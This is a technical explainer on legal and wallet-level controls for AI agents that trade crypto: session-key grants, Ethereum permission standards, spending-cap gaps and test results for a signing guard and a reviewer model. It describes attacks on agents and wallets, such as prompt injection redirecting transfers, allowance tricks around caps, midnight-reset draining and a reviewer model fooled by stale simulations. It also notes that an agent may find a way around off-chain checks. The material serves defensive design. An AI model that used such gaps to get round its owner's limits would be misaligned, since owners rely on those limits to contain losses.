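Unlike a company, which mainly protects its owner, a trust mainly protects the fund. The trustee holds the money for someone else's benefit, so the trustee's personal creditors usually can't take it. But an ordinary trust in English law is not a legal person, so people who deal with it have claims against the trustee, who can then recover the cost from the fund if it has enough money. An owner who acts as trustee is therefore still liable for the agent's debts, and a professional trustee may ask the owner to promise to cover them.

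Putting the fund in a company still leaves people formally in charge. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a digital certificate would show which actions were its own. The paper argues that the AI systems would have a reason to avoid causing harm, because paying damages would use up money they need for their goals.

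Heine and Quintavalla disagree with Arbel and colleagues about incentives. Roman law could influence how a slave behaved, but they think legal incentives would be useless for AI systems themselves. Even if Arbel and colleagues are right, the incentive can be no larger than the fund. The prospect of losing a 5,000-dollar fund is unlikely to deter an agent from a fraudulent trade that could bring in 50,000 dollars.

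In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several options, including making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". A group of AI and robotics experts rejected this idea on technical, legal and ethical grounds in an open letter in April 2018, and the Commission's AI plans that month didn't mention it. *Apples, oranges, robots* (Pagallo, 2018) reviews two further objections, from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. People could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and a robot could run out of money and leave its victims with nobody to pay them. Pagallo agrees that robots shouldn't become legal persons for the time being, but argues that a digital peculium doesn't require legal personhood. He notes that the European Union itself operated for almost two decades without legal personality.

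The objection about empty accounts also applies to the peculium. An electronic person with 5,000 dollars can pay only 5,000 dollars of a 20,000-dollar claim, just like a company or a vault with the same amount. A minimum level of capital or insurance protects victims, whatever the law calls the holder. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends starting with full liability for the agent's creator or operator, then gradually moving towards compulsory insurance and cryptocurrency deposits that would pay for any harm the agent caused.

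The case for legal personality is stronger when there is no owner to sue, because the owner has died or is hiding behind anonymous companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares such an agent to a ship, which maritime law treats as a person so that claimants have someone to sue when the owners are far away. However, a court can have a ship seized in port, while a judgment against an agent may be impossible to collect if only the agent can sign for its money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) raises the related question of who counts as the operator when an agent holds its own keys.

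## Permissions and spending limits in the wallet

An agent with a $5,000 vault can still lose all of it. The owner can lower the possible loss by limiting what the agent's session key may sign. The size of the reduction depends on what the key may do and on details such as the hour a daily cap resets.

### From grant to trade

A smart account can serve as the vault if its code gives the owner and the agent different rights. Suppose the owner wants the agent to trade ether on one exchange. A trade then takes four steps:

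1. The owner signs a grant, which is a message containing the session key's address and the terms. Here the key may call the swap function of one exchange contract and spend up to 2,000 USDC a day until 31 December.
2. The agent decides to swap 500 USDC, prepares the transaction and signs it with the session key.
3. The account's code works out which key signed, confirms that the owner signed the grant, and compares the transaction with the terms. It adds 500 to the day's running total.
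4. If everything fits, the account calls the exchange contract. If any test fails, the transaction reverts and the 500 USDC stays in the account.

If a prompt injection causes the agent to sign a transfer of 5,000 USDC to a stranger, the account rejects it because the grant covers only swaps. The session key also needs no funds of its own. In MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, the agent's session account holds no tokens and exists only to request and use permissions.

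### Four Ethereum standards

Wallets can enforce such grants without a common standard, and some did for years, but an agent's developers then have to rewrite its software for each wallet. Ethereum's developers publish shared rules as numbered proposals. Those labelled EIP can change the network itself, while those labelled ERC describe how contracts and wallets should work together.

Ethereum's *ERC-4337* standardizes how smart accounts receive and check instructions. The agent sends a signed message, called a UserOperation, to a bundler, a computer that packs messages from many accounts into one ordinary transaction. The transaction calls a shared contract named EntryPoint, which calls each account's code to check its message and runs the action only if the check succeeds. Each account defines what counts as a valid signature, so its code can accept a session key for swaps and require the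 owner's key for everything else. The account can also set a start and end time for each message.

EntryPoint checks all the messages in a bundle before it carries out any of them, so a spending cap can fail if the account tests it during the check but updates the running total only when it acts. Two swaps of 2,000 USDC in one bundle could then both pass under a cap of 2,000. Bundlers normally take one message per account, but a thief can submit a bundle directly. The account should test the cap and update the total in one step, as Wang's signing program does off the blockchain.

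The ERC-4337 standard is now final. *ERC-4337* (Lee, 2026), a wallet developer's retrospective, reports about 1.22 billion UserOperations from 62.9 million account addresses. In the past year, someone other than the user paid the fee for roughly 90–99% of monthly volume. This usage is good evidence that the shared infrastructure works, but weak evidence about spending limits, because most of the demand came from apps that wanted to cover their users' fees. Lee considers session keys a narrow but lasting success, and notes that the standard doesn't define what a permission means.

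EIP-7702, live since 7 May 2025, lets an ordinary account use a contract's code. Secondary sources often describe this use as temporary. Rock'n'Block's *How EIP-7702 Works* says an account runs contract code "temporarily", and *EIP-7702*, a page in the documentation for Cosmos, another family of blockchains, states that the delegation ends with the transaction.

On Ethereum, an account's delegation to smart contract code has no time limit. *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) defines a transaction that "permanently sets the code" of an account. The code stays until the account's original key signs a replacement or clears it by pointing to address zero. An owner who tries out a smart account and forgets about it will still have its code a year later. The code also stays if the rest of the transaction that set it fails. The first draft removed the code after each transaction, but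 Buterin and colleagues dropped that design because they expected some apps to use it for one-off scripts that would compete with proper smart accounts.

Under EIP-7702, the code that an account points to has unrestricted access to the account, so any spending limits must come from that code. A user who signs for the wrong code can give a phisher control of the account. The original key also keeps full control, but a published Ethereum proposal would extend EIP-7702 to let the account's code permanently disable that key.

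Under Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, an agent sends the owner's grant of permission and the action it wants to a contract called a Delegation Manager, which checks the grant and then calls the owner's account to carry out the action. If the agent submits several actions together, such as a token allowance and a swap, either all of them go through or none does. Because a grant may have expired or been revoked by the owner since it was last used, *ERC-7710* recommends simulating each action first. It also warns that a grant can still become invalid between the simulation and the real transaction.

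*ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) didn't mention AI when it was proposed, but the July 2026 text lists bounded permissions for AI agents among its uses. The proposal was still a draft in April, and the July text ends its discussion of security with the words "Needs discussion". MetaMask has nevertheless built its delegation system on ERC-7710.

*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent's software asks a wallet for permission. The request gives the session account's address, the kind of permission, the amount and any rules, such as an expiry date. The wallet shows the request to the owner, who approves or rejects it. The owner can sometimes change the amount first, so the software must read the reply to find out what it may do. *ERC-7715* leaves each wallet to enforce the terms and states that users must ultimately trust their wallet software to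 do so correctly.

This standard is also a draft that is already in use. Eco's *ERC-7715 Session Keys 2026* lists Coinbase, ZeroDev, Biconomy and Safe as adopters, but uses a different name for the main command than the April text does. Software written for one version of a draft may fail with a wallet that follows another.

A readable permission request can also mislead users about what it allows. In one of MetaMask's examples, a user lets an app spend 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ether. The approval screen shows the start time, amount and period, but none of these requires the app to buy ether. A dishonest app could keep the money, so the user should be prepared to lose up to 300 USDC over 30 days.

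### Kinds of limit and their gaps

MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists limits that an owner can attach to a grant. A separate small contract enforces each limit, and an action goes ahead only if it passes every contract's check. The table shows the main kinds of limit, with examples for the 5,000-dollar vault.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 500 USDC per transaction | Ten transactions in a row can take 5,000 USDC |
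| Period | 2,000 USDC a day | A thief can use two days' allowances within minutes, one on each side of the reset |
| Token | Spend only USDC | The agent can still spend it on a worthless token |
| Contract | Only one exchange's contract | The agent can call any function of that contract |
| Function | Only the swap function | The caller may choose the recipient and the price |
| Recipient | Only the vault | The price can still be bad |
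| Expiry | Until 31 December | The agent can do anything the other limits allow before then |

Token allowances can bypass a spending cap that counts only transfers. Suppose a grant lets the agent call any function of the USDC contract. A thief with the session key can give another address an allowance of 5,000 USDC. This moves no money, so the total counted against the cap stays at zero. The other address can then take the 5,000 USDC through the token contract without using the session key. An allowance can also outlast the key that created it. The grant should therefore either forbid new allowances or permit them only for the exchange contract, in the exact amount of each swap.

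The recipient of a swap can be hard to check. The recipient's address is one value in the transaction's data field, and MetaMask's rule compares the bytes at a chosen position with the bytes the owner expects, which works if the address is always in the same place. MetaMask warns that checking inputs of variable length, such as a list of tokens to trade through, is "tedious and error-prone". Some exchanges have a single general function that accepts a list of commands, so an allowlist containing that function permits every command. An exchange that always pays the account that called it is easier to use safely.

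Separate limits may add up to more than the owner intended. A cap of 2,000 USDC a day and another of 1 ether a day let a thief take 4,500 dollars a day at the ether price assumed earlier. Wang's system limits each token separately and doesn't combine the limits. It also approves an action if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so an old, generous policy can allow what a new, strict one forbids. If each grant has its own running total, two grants of 2,000 USDC a day allow 4,000.

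Cobo's *Spend limits* explains that an owner can set a cap in token units instead of dollars. A token cap doesn't need a price oracle, but its dollar value changes with the token's price. A limit of 0.8 ether that is worth 2,000 dollars when it is set will be worth 4,000 if the price doubles. In the online discussion of *ERC-7715*, one reader asked whether wallets could update permissions as prices change, and nobody in the thread answered.

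Network fees need their own cap. Without one, according to Alchemy's *Session Key Supported Permissions*, a thief with a session key can drain the account's ether through fees. The thief can attach a very high fee to a message, submit the bundle containing it and receive most of the fee, because under ERC-4337 whoever submits a bundle chooses the address that collects its fees. If the vault keeps 0.2 ether for fees, that puts another 500 dollars at risk, whatever the cap on USDC.

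### How much a stolen key can cost

Suppose the vault holds 5,000 USDC and has a daily cap of 2,000 USDC that resets at midnight. A thief steals the session key at 6 p.m. on Monday, when the agent hasn't traded that day and the full daily allowance is still available. The owner notices the theft and revokes the key at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, 36 hours later.

If the key may transfer money to any address, the thief takes 2,000 USDC on Monday evening, another 2,000 just after midnight, and the remaining 1,000 at the next midnight. The 36 hours touch three calendar days, so the daily caps allow 6,000 in total, more than the wallet held. The cap delays the total loss by 30 hours but does not prevent it.

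In general, a period of *H* hours can include parts of at most ⌈*H*/24⌉ + 1 calendar days, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a balance *B* and a daily cap *C*, the thief can take at most the smaller of *B* and *C* × (⌈*H*/24⌉ + 1). The limit can be lower depending on the start time. A thief who has the key for 36 hours starting at 6 a.m. can use it on only two calendar days, and can take 4,000.

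A thief can take much less if the key can only make swaps, the proceeds must return to the vault, and the account rejects any price more than 3% below an independent price. The thief can then profit only by making the agent trade at a bad price with someone who shares the gains. Over three days, the caps allow 6,000 dollars of swaps if the thief trades some of the ether back for USDC. Bad prices can take at most 3% of that, or 180 dollars, in addition to fees and market losses.

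This bound depends on both the price limit and the cap. With the price limit alone, a thief could swap back and forth repeatedly, and the vault would lose 3% on each swap and half its value after 23. The cap must also count trades in both directions. If it counts only USDC spent, the thief can buy 2,000 dollars of ether each day and sell it straight back, which raises the bound from 180 to about 355 dollars.

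A thief can also waste the owner's money on fees by splitting one large swap into hundreds of tiny ones. At 75 cents each, 1,000 swaps would cost the owner 750 dollars, more than four times the loss from bad prices. A fee cap of 5 dollars a day would limit fees to 15 dollars over the three days, bringing the total loss to at most 195 dollars.

Market losses have no such bound. The thief could convert all 5,000 USDC into ether within the 36 hours, which could cost the vault up to 150 dollars in bad prices. If ether then fell by 20%, the vault would lose another 970 dollars. Preventing such a loss requires a rule based on the wallet's total value.

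### The midnight problem

If the spending limit resets at midnight, a thief who has the key for only a few minutes can take two days' allowance by transferring 2,000 USDC at 23:59 and another 2,000 at 00:01. This removes 80% of the vault in two minutes, despite a cap of 40% a day. A thief who steals the key earlier can wait until midnight.

Many wallets count days this way because it requires little computation or storage. Stellar's *Advanced contract account patterns*, a guide for another blockchain, describes an account that divides the current time in seconds by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. When the whole-number part of the result changes, the running total resets to zero. The account needs to store only a total and a day number. The reset comes at midnight Universal Time, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter and 9 a.m. in Tokyo. In MetaMask's version, the owner chooses when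 the first period starts, and later periods follow at fixed intervals.

A rolling window closes this gap. The account adds up everything spent in the previous 24 hours and rejects any transaction that would bring the total above 2,000. If the thief takes 2,000 at 23:59, the total is still 2,000 at 00:01, so the thief cannot take more until 23:59 the next day. In the 36-hour theft, the thief could take 2,000 at 6 p.m. on Monday and another 2,000 at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, leaving 1,000 in the vault.

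| What the key may do | How the cap resets | Most lost within minutes | Most lost in 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to anyone | At midnight | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Transfer to anyone | Rolling 24 hours | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Swap at up to 3% below the independent price | At midnight | $120 | $180 |
| Swap at up to 3% below the independent price | Rolling 24 hours | $60 | $120 |

The figures for swaps exclude fees and market losses. Changing what the key may do cuts the possible loss by more than 95%, compared with 20% to 50% for changing how the cap resets. Forbidding transfers is therefore the better choice for an owner who can make only one improvement.

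A true rolling window costs more to run, because the account must store the time and amount of each recent transaction. On Ethereum, storing a new value uses about as much gas as a plain transfer, which costs roughly 11 cents at a gas price of 2 gwei. Kova's wallet software keeps such a list and regularly deletes expired entries so the list doesn't grow indefinitely.

A cap labeled "rolling" may still reset all at once. Klink describes its daily cap as a rolling 24-hour budget that prevents the "midnight burst", but its code resets the total to zero at the first transfer made at least 24 hours after the current window opened. If the agent opens a window with a small transfer at 3 p.m. on Monday, a thief who works out the reset time can spend nearly 2,000 USDC at 2:59 p.m. on Tuesday and another 2,000 a minute later.

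An owner whose wallet offers only limits that reset each calendar day can get some of the same protection by halving the cap. With a limit of 1,000 USDC a day, the agent can't lose more than 2,000 in any 24-hour period, because the period overlaps at most two calendar days. However, the agent can trade only half as much each day.

A wallet can also release the allowance gradually. In one example from MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes*, a user receives 10 USDC at the start and 0.1 USDC more each second, up to 100 USDC. A rate of 2,000 USDC a day is about 0.023 a second. At that rate, if the agent has already spent everything released so far, a thief with 36 hours can take 3,000 USDC. But unused allowance builds up, so after two days without spending, a thief could take 4,000 at once, as with the midnight reset. MetaMask's periodic caps prevent this buildup because any allowance left at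 the end of a period is lost.

A second, longer cap helps against slow thefts. Wang's system combines rolling daily and weekly budgets with a monthly one. If the agent usually spends 400 dollars a day, a weekly cap of 3,000 would rarely block its trades, but would reduce the 36-hour loss from 4,000 under a rolling daily cap alone to 3,000. Wang warns that even with these caps, a thief can spend the whole remaining daily budget within seconds.

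### Why the rules stay simple

These limits are all simple enough for a smart contract to check, but an owner's real wishes are usually vaguer. For example, an owner might tell an agent not to buy anything that looks like a scam. A smart contract can't judge that, though it can check whether a token is on a list.

Gong therefore recommends placing spending caps, approved counterparties and time limits as close to the wallet as possible, where they still hold if the software that runs the agent misbehaves. Questions that require interpretation, such as whether an approved counterparty suits a particular trade, should in Gong's view stay off the blockchain. A policy engine can handle them and pass doubtful cases to a person.

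Gong argues for keeping complicated policies off the blockchain because they would be rigid, expensive and too public there. In the vault example, every extra test adds to the fee for every trade, even harmless ones. A thief could read the account's stored totals to learn how much allowance is left and when it resets, and rival traders could see which tokens an agent is allowed to buy. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Chainbot used to hide its settings, might eventually keep spending policies secret too, but Gong regards them as a specialised technique that can't replace good governance.

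An agent may find a way around an off-chain check, so the owner should set the on-chain limits on the assumption that every other check has failed. In the vault example, a reviewing program might normally limit the agent to 500 dollars of trades a day, but the owner should still expect that a thief could use the full on-chain limit of 2,000 dollars.

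## Checking each trade before and during execution

A trade can stay under every spending cap and still be a bad one, so an owner also needs a check on each trade.

Suppose the agent proposes to swap 10,000 USDC when ether costs 2,500 dollars, so that a perfect trade would bring in 4 ether. The owner can choose among four kinds of check:

- **Allowlist:** The limits on contracts, functions and recipients described earlier don't cover the price, and they block honest exchanges that nobody has added.
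- **Reviewer model:** A second language model reads the owner's request and the proposed transaction, and answers "allow" or "deny". It can notice that the trade does not fit the request, but it can also make mistakes.
- **Simulation:** A trial run on a copy of the blockchain shows what the wallet would gain and lose before anyone signs.
- **Post-condition:** The wallet tests the result at the end of the real transaction and cancels everything if the test fails. The minimum output in the earlier 500-dollar swap worked this way, though the exchange enforced it.

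Only the post-condition runs while the trade executes. The other checks finish earlier, so the pool's balances, a token's fees or even a contract's code may change after they finish. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this "state drift". Security engineers call the general problem time-of-check to time-of-use, and *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of it in language-model agents. Lilienthal and Hong rewrote prompts, watched for changes, and merged the check and the action into one tool. Together, these measures reduced the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

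### What can change after the check

Someone who sees a pending trade can profit by trading ahead of it, which is known as front-running. In a sandwich attack, the attacker buys the same token just before the victim does, which raises the price, and sells just afterwards. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes one from 10 May 2025 in which a trader paid 0.83 ether for the token RATO. The trader received 157.4 million RATO instead of 167.1 million, or 5.8% less, and the attacker made about $128. The data firm EigenPhi counted more than 4,400 such attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

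A simulation run before the attacker's purchase would have shown 167.1 million. Ten of the browser wallets and security checkers examined in *WalletProbe* (2025) simulate transactions. An earlier transaction in the same block can make the previews from all ten wrong. *WalletProbe* describes this as an inherent limitation, because a simulator can't predict which transactions will come first.

An attacker may also change the contract that the victim is about to use. Vumetric's *New Web3 attack exploits transaction simulations to steal crypto* (January 2025) reported that one such theft took 143.45 ether, worth about $460,000. According to Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, the wallet's preview showed the user receiving a tiny payment. The attackers then altered the contract, the user signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet.

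Sending trades privately, so that other traders can't see them in advance, reduces front-running but doesn't end it. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) studied trades made with some form of protection on six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026. They found 28 million sandwich attacks on Solana, which earned the attackers $345 million after fees. They also found about 30,600 among private transactions on Ethereum, and none on Arbitrum or Monad.

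On Base, the network that Coinbase's agent wallets use, they found 1,889 attacks that made only $2,416 in total profit. Some attackers didn't need to see pending trades because their victims traded so predictably. An agent that buys at the same hour every day, as in Coinbase's example, is also easy to anticipate, though a $20 purchase is hardly worth attacking. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) likewise found that on networks built on top of Ethereum, most trades that look like sandwich attacks aren't, and the median profit is near zero.

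Most changes between check and execution come from other people's ordinary trades. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) reran transactions from September 2025 on slightly older copies of the blockchain. For transactions with exchanges, lenders and similar contracts, it compared the values that the original and the rerun wrote to the same places in storage. With a copy from the end of the preceding block, 68% of these values matched on Ethereum and 64% on Base. With a copy five blocks older, which is about a minute on Ethereum and ten seconds on Base, 52% and 43% matched.

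A mismatch may be worth less than a cent, so these figures don't show how much money is at stake. *Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025) gives a better indication by measuring differences in price. On Ethereum, several companies compete to assemble each block, and Canidio and Pahari replayed the same swaps in the rival versions. They found that 96.7% of users' swaps succeeded in every version that contained them. For half of the swaps, at least two-thirds of the prices were within 0.043% of that swap's average. But for 7% of swaps, at least a third of the prices differed from the average by more than 1%. The data cover only eight minutes of December 2024, but if those minutes were typical, a simulated price is close enough for most swaps and can be off by more than 1% for a few.

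### A rule for acceptable losses

Proof-Gated Signing combines a simulation with post-conditions. A program called the guard holds the signing key, so the agent can propose transactions but can't sign them. The guard simulates each proposal and tests the result against the owner's policy. It signs only if the wallet will enforce a minimum result when the trade executes.

The main rule of the policy is *L* ≤ *sV* + *f*. *V* is the value that leaves the wallet, and *L* is the loss, which is *V* minus the value that comes in. Payments to approved recipients count towards neither. The owner chooses *s*, the share of a trade that may go to fees and slippage, and *f*, a fixed amount that gives small trades some room. Ghosh's tests set *s* to 3% and *f* to 25 dollars.

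The losses so far plus the loss on the new trade also may not exceed the session budget, which was 5,000 dollars in the tests.

The guard values the tokens using prices from an oracle. These may be slightly off, so the guard requires the rule to hold for every price within a band, which in this example is 0.5% above or below the reported price. The worst case is USDC at 1.005 dollars and ether at 2,487.50 dollars, because the wallet then gives up the most value and receives the least.

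Suppose the simulation shows the wallet receiving 3.96 ether, worth 9,900 dollars at the reported price. In the worst case, the wallet gives up 10,050 dollars and receives 9,850.50, a loss of 199.50. The rule allows a loss of up to 25 dollars plus 3% of 10,050, which is 326.50, so the trade passes.

The guard then sets the minimum amount of ether it will accept at 1% below the simulated amount, because prices move a little between the check and execution. This minimum is 3.9204 ether, worth 9,801 dollars. The worst-case loss is then about 298 dollars, which is still within the limit.

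| Ether in the simulation | Value at the reported price | Worst-case loss | Allowed loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.96 | $9,900 | $199.50 | $326.50 | Sign, with a minimum of 3.9204 ether |
| 3.92 | $9,800 | $299.00 | $326.50 | Sign, with a minimum of 3.92 ether |
| 3.904 | $9,760 | $338.80 | $326.50 | Refuse |

If the simulated result is 3.92 ether, the trade passes, but a result 1% lower would break the rule, so the guard removes the tolerance and requires at least the full simulated amount. Because the guard allows for errors in the reported price, it also rejects some acceptable trades. At 3.904 ether, for example, it rejects the trade although the loss at the reported price is only 240 dollars.

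The guard uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds numbers satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none. The guard uses it to search for prices within the band, and a result at or above the minimum, that would break the policy. If no such numbers exist, the policy holds in every case. For the swap that brings 3.904 ether, the solver would find the prices that produce the 338.80-dollar loss, and the guard would return them to the agent as the reason for refusal.

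Ghosh acknowledges that this rule doesn't need a solver, because hand-written code that checks the extreme prices would give the same answer. A solver is more useful when the owner adds conditions that link several tokens, such as a minimum total holding of stablecoins.

### Enforcing the minimum

When the swap executes, the wallet records its balances, calls the exchange, and reads the balances again. If it has gained less than 3.9204 ether or paid more than 10,000 USDC, it cancels the whole transaction. It also checks that no other token it tracks has decreased, that token allowances are no larger than in the simulation, and that approved recipients got their money. This all happens in one transaction, so nobody can act between the trade and the checks.

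The guarantee holds even if the state changes before the trade executes, because the proof covers the trade's result and assumes nothing about what happened beforehand. If a front-runner moves the price so that the swap would bring only 3.91 ether, the transaction reverts and the owner loses only the network fee. If the swap would bring 3.93 ether, the trade goes through and satisfies the policy, because the solver has already proved that any result of 3.9204 or more does. The guarantee also holds if the contract's code changed or if any number of other trades came first.

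The tolerance still allows a front-runner who can read the minimum to push the result down from 3.96 to 3.9204 ether, which would cost the owner 99 dollars. A smaller tolerance reduces this loss but makes more legitimate trades fail.

Exchanges can enforce a minimum on the amount of the token bought, which would also stop many sandwich attacks. However, the agent normally sets that minimum, and a misled agent may set it to zero. The minimum also covers only the token that the wallet is buying, so it would not catch a transfer to a stranger hidden in the same batch. The guard calculates its own minimums and applies them to the whole wallet.

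The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to sign, the wallet's code is correct, the tokens report balances honestly, and the real price lies within the band. Suppose the oracle still reports 2,600 dollars after ether has fallen to 2,500. A swap that brings in only 3.85 ether then appears to be worth 10,010 dollars and passes the check, although the owner has lost 375 dollars. The guard also doesn't detect permissions that the owner or agent signs outside a transaction, which some tokens accept as allowances.

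In Ghosh's tests, the checks added a median of about 41,000 gas to transactions that would otherwise have used about 90,000. The added gas costs 21 cents at a gas price of 2 gwei and an ether price of 2,500 dollars. The guard usually decided in under a fifth of a second.

### Results in 260 test cases

Ghosh built a small simulated market with five honest exchange pools and a wallet holding about $1.85 million. The test had 140 harmful cases of 14 types and 120 harmless ones of 12 types. A case counted as harmful if, with no defence in place, money went to an attacker, money was destroyed, or the wallet lost ownership of its vault. This definition didn't depend on the guard's rules.

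| Check | Harmful cases prevented | Harmless cases passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation with the loss rule | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| Full guard | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful cases, the state changed between the check and execution. Simulation missed all 50. The allowlist missed 40 and stopped the other ten only because the contract that changed wasn't on the list. With the full guard, attackers gained nothing in any of the 50. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions. In the other ten, the attacker could read the minimums in advance but found no profitable trade within them, because the exchange's commission on buying and selling would have exceeded the tolerance. In a market with lower commissions or larger trades,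 the attacker might have gained something.

In the 90 harmful cases without such a change, the allowlist stopped all 90 and simulation stopped 81. Most of these attacks used addresses that the owner had never approved. But the allowlist also refused 20 harmless swaps on a legitimate exchange pool that wasn't on the list. The guard refused only three harmless swaps, each for more than $100,000 in a small pool. These swaps cost between 2.2% and 2.6%, which was under the 3% limit until the guard allowed for the price band.

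Ghosh tested a reviewer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a subset of 60 harmful and 60 harmless cases. The reviewer prevented 58.3% of the harmful cases, while the full guard prevented 93.3% of them. The reviewer also detected some risks that a simulation can't show. It denied all five swaps that an attacker was about to sandwich, because the agent had set no minimum price. It also denied all five harmless swaps with no minimum price, which is reasonable caution.

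The reviewer had more trouble with fakes. It approved all five deposits into a fake bridge, a contract posing as a service that moves tokens between blockchains, because they looked just like real deposits. The guard blocked them because money left the wallet and nothing came back. It would block deposits into a real bridge for the same reason, so the owner has to approve real bridges separately.

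Giving the reviewer the simulation results didn't change its overall prevention rate, but raised its approval of harmless cases from 85% to 98%. It caught all five swaps in a fake exchange pool, compared with one before. But when an attacker planned to replace a contract's code after the check, the reviewer approved all five transactions, up from two. The simulation had run on the old code and found no problem, which seems to have made the reviewer more likely to approve. An owner who uses both a reviewer and simulation should therefore tell the reviewer that a simulation only shows what a transaction would have done when the simulation ran, and still have the wallet enforce the result.

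### Many small losses

In all nine harmful cases that the guard failed to prevent, the agent made 20 to 30 swaps in an attacker's pool and lost about 1.8% on each. No single swap broke the 3% rule, so the guard allowed them until the session budget ran out. The attacker gained $4,530 to $4,760 per case, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without the guard. In a tenth case of this type, the guard blocked the first swap because it would have lost too much.

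The budget resets with each session. If the owner starts a new session every day and doesn't notice the losses, the attacker can take nearly 5,000 dollars a day. The same budget would barely protect the 5,000-dollar vault described earlier. Ghosh's budget was about 0.27% of the test wallet, and the same share of the vault would be 13.50 dollars. The ordinary 0.3% commission on nine 500-dollar swaps would use that up.

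The fixed allowance also matters more for a small vault. If *f* is 25 dollars, a 100-dollar swap is allowed to lose 28 dollars, and a 25-dollar swap is allowed to lose its full value. An owner whose agent makes small trades should lower *f* to a dollar or less.

A tight budget can also stop honest trading, because it counts fees and slippage as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 random harmless transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget blocked nine, in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. When Ghosh let the pools' prices drift from the oracle's, only 155 passed. Ghosh suggests making the budget depend on trading volume. However, an attacker who can make the agent trade more can then enlarge the budget, unless a spending cap limits the volume.

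An allowlist would have stopped the slow drain in this test, because the attacker's pool wasn't on it. Together, the allowlist and the full guard would have prevented all 140 harmful cases and allowed 100 of the 120 harmless ones. Neither would stop a similar drain through an approved pool.

### How far to trust the test

Ghosh alone designed both the guard and the attacks, so the 93.6% doesn't estimate how often the guard would work in real markets. The percentages also depend on the mix of cases. Without the 50 cases in which the state changed, simulation would have prevented 90% instead of 57.9%. The results for each type of attack are more useful because they show which check stops each attack, and why.

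The market was simple too. Its oracle prices never changed, all its pools used the basic pricing rule described earlier, and Ghosh didn't replay any real thefts. A second run gave identical results in every case, but because it used the same code, it shows only that the software behaves consistently.

Ghosh tried to break the guard, and an independent audit of the first draft found a flaw. The guard had counted the amount that the agent meant to pay, but some tokens deduct a fee during the transfer. An attacker who controlled such a token could raise the fee after the check and keep most of the payment. The wallet's balance would still change exactly as the simulation had predicted, so only a test of what the recipient received could catch this. Without that test, the guard would have prevented 121 harmful cases instead of 131. The original proof did not rule out the attack because it was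 about the wrong quantity.

All the language models in the study were versions of Claude, and another model might do better or worse as a reviewer. The choice of model can matter a great deal. In *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, Yin (2026) put safety checks around several models and gave them 60 difficult requests. The checks raised the pass rate by about 74 percentage points for two models that readily moved money, but by only about 3 points for one that was already cautious.

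### Post-conditions in use

Some wallets and blockchains already enforce simpler post-conditions. The Phantom wallet adds them to users' Solana transactions through a program called Lighthouse. When a simulation shows no change in a token balance, Phantom can add a test that cancels the transaction if the balance does change. This would stop thefts like the one of 143.45 ether, in which the preview looked harmless. Phantom warns developers that the tests can also block transactions that would otherwise succeed.

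The Stacks blockchain has post-conditions built into its protocol. In an example from its guide, a user agrees to donate 5 of the network's coins, but the contract would take 100, so the network cancels the transaction. These conditions cover who sends what, but not who owns it at the end. For a swap, they could require the exchange to send a minimum amount, but could not check that the owner receives it. Since March 2026, Stacks has had a mode that restricts only what leaves the signer's account, which suits trades that pass through several contracts in unpredictable ways.

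Ethereum has no such feature in its protocol, so a wallet like Ghosh's must read the balance of each token it protects. Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-7906*, propose letting a transaction end with a test that can check every change it made to balances, stored data and code. Their proposal is still a draft and depends on another proposal. They advise fixing any prices or minimums in the test when the transaction is signed, because the transaction itself might move an oracle's price before the test runs. Ghosh's wallet does this by using a set amount of ether as its minimum.

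Forshtat and colleagues also warn that a test covers only the transaction that includes it. The holder of an old token allowance can still use it in a separate transaction. Tests can miss repeated trades for the same reason. In the wallet that Yin describes, software wrongly reported that a swap of $200 in stablecoins had failed, and a retry made the swap again. A post-condition would have passed both swaps if each got a fair price. To catch the duplicate, the wallet must check whether the first swap went through before it signs another.

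## Changing the limits and stopping the agent

An owner sometimes needs to change an agent's limits, because prices move and the first settings are often too tight or too loose. The agent itself must not be able to change them.

In a smart account, the code determines which keys can change the limits. Usually only the owner's key can, but a developer who can replace the account's code can change them too. The code can also apply a lower cap at once but delay a higher one, for example by a day. If an attacker tricks the owner into raising a cap from $2,000 to $5,000 a day, the owner has a day to notice and cancel the change.

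### Coinbase's Agent Controls

When a company enforces the limits, the owner changes them by logging in. Coinbase announced one such system, Agent Controls, on 11 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). It applies to Coinbase for Agents, a service that lets an AI assistant trade in a customer's exchange account. When the service opened in June, customers could confine an agent to a separate portfolio, but Coinbase was still promising limits on trade size and spending.

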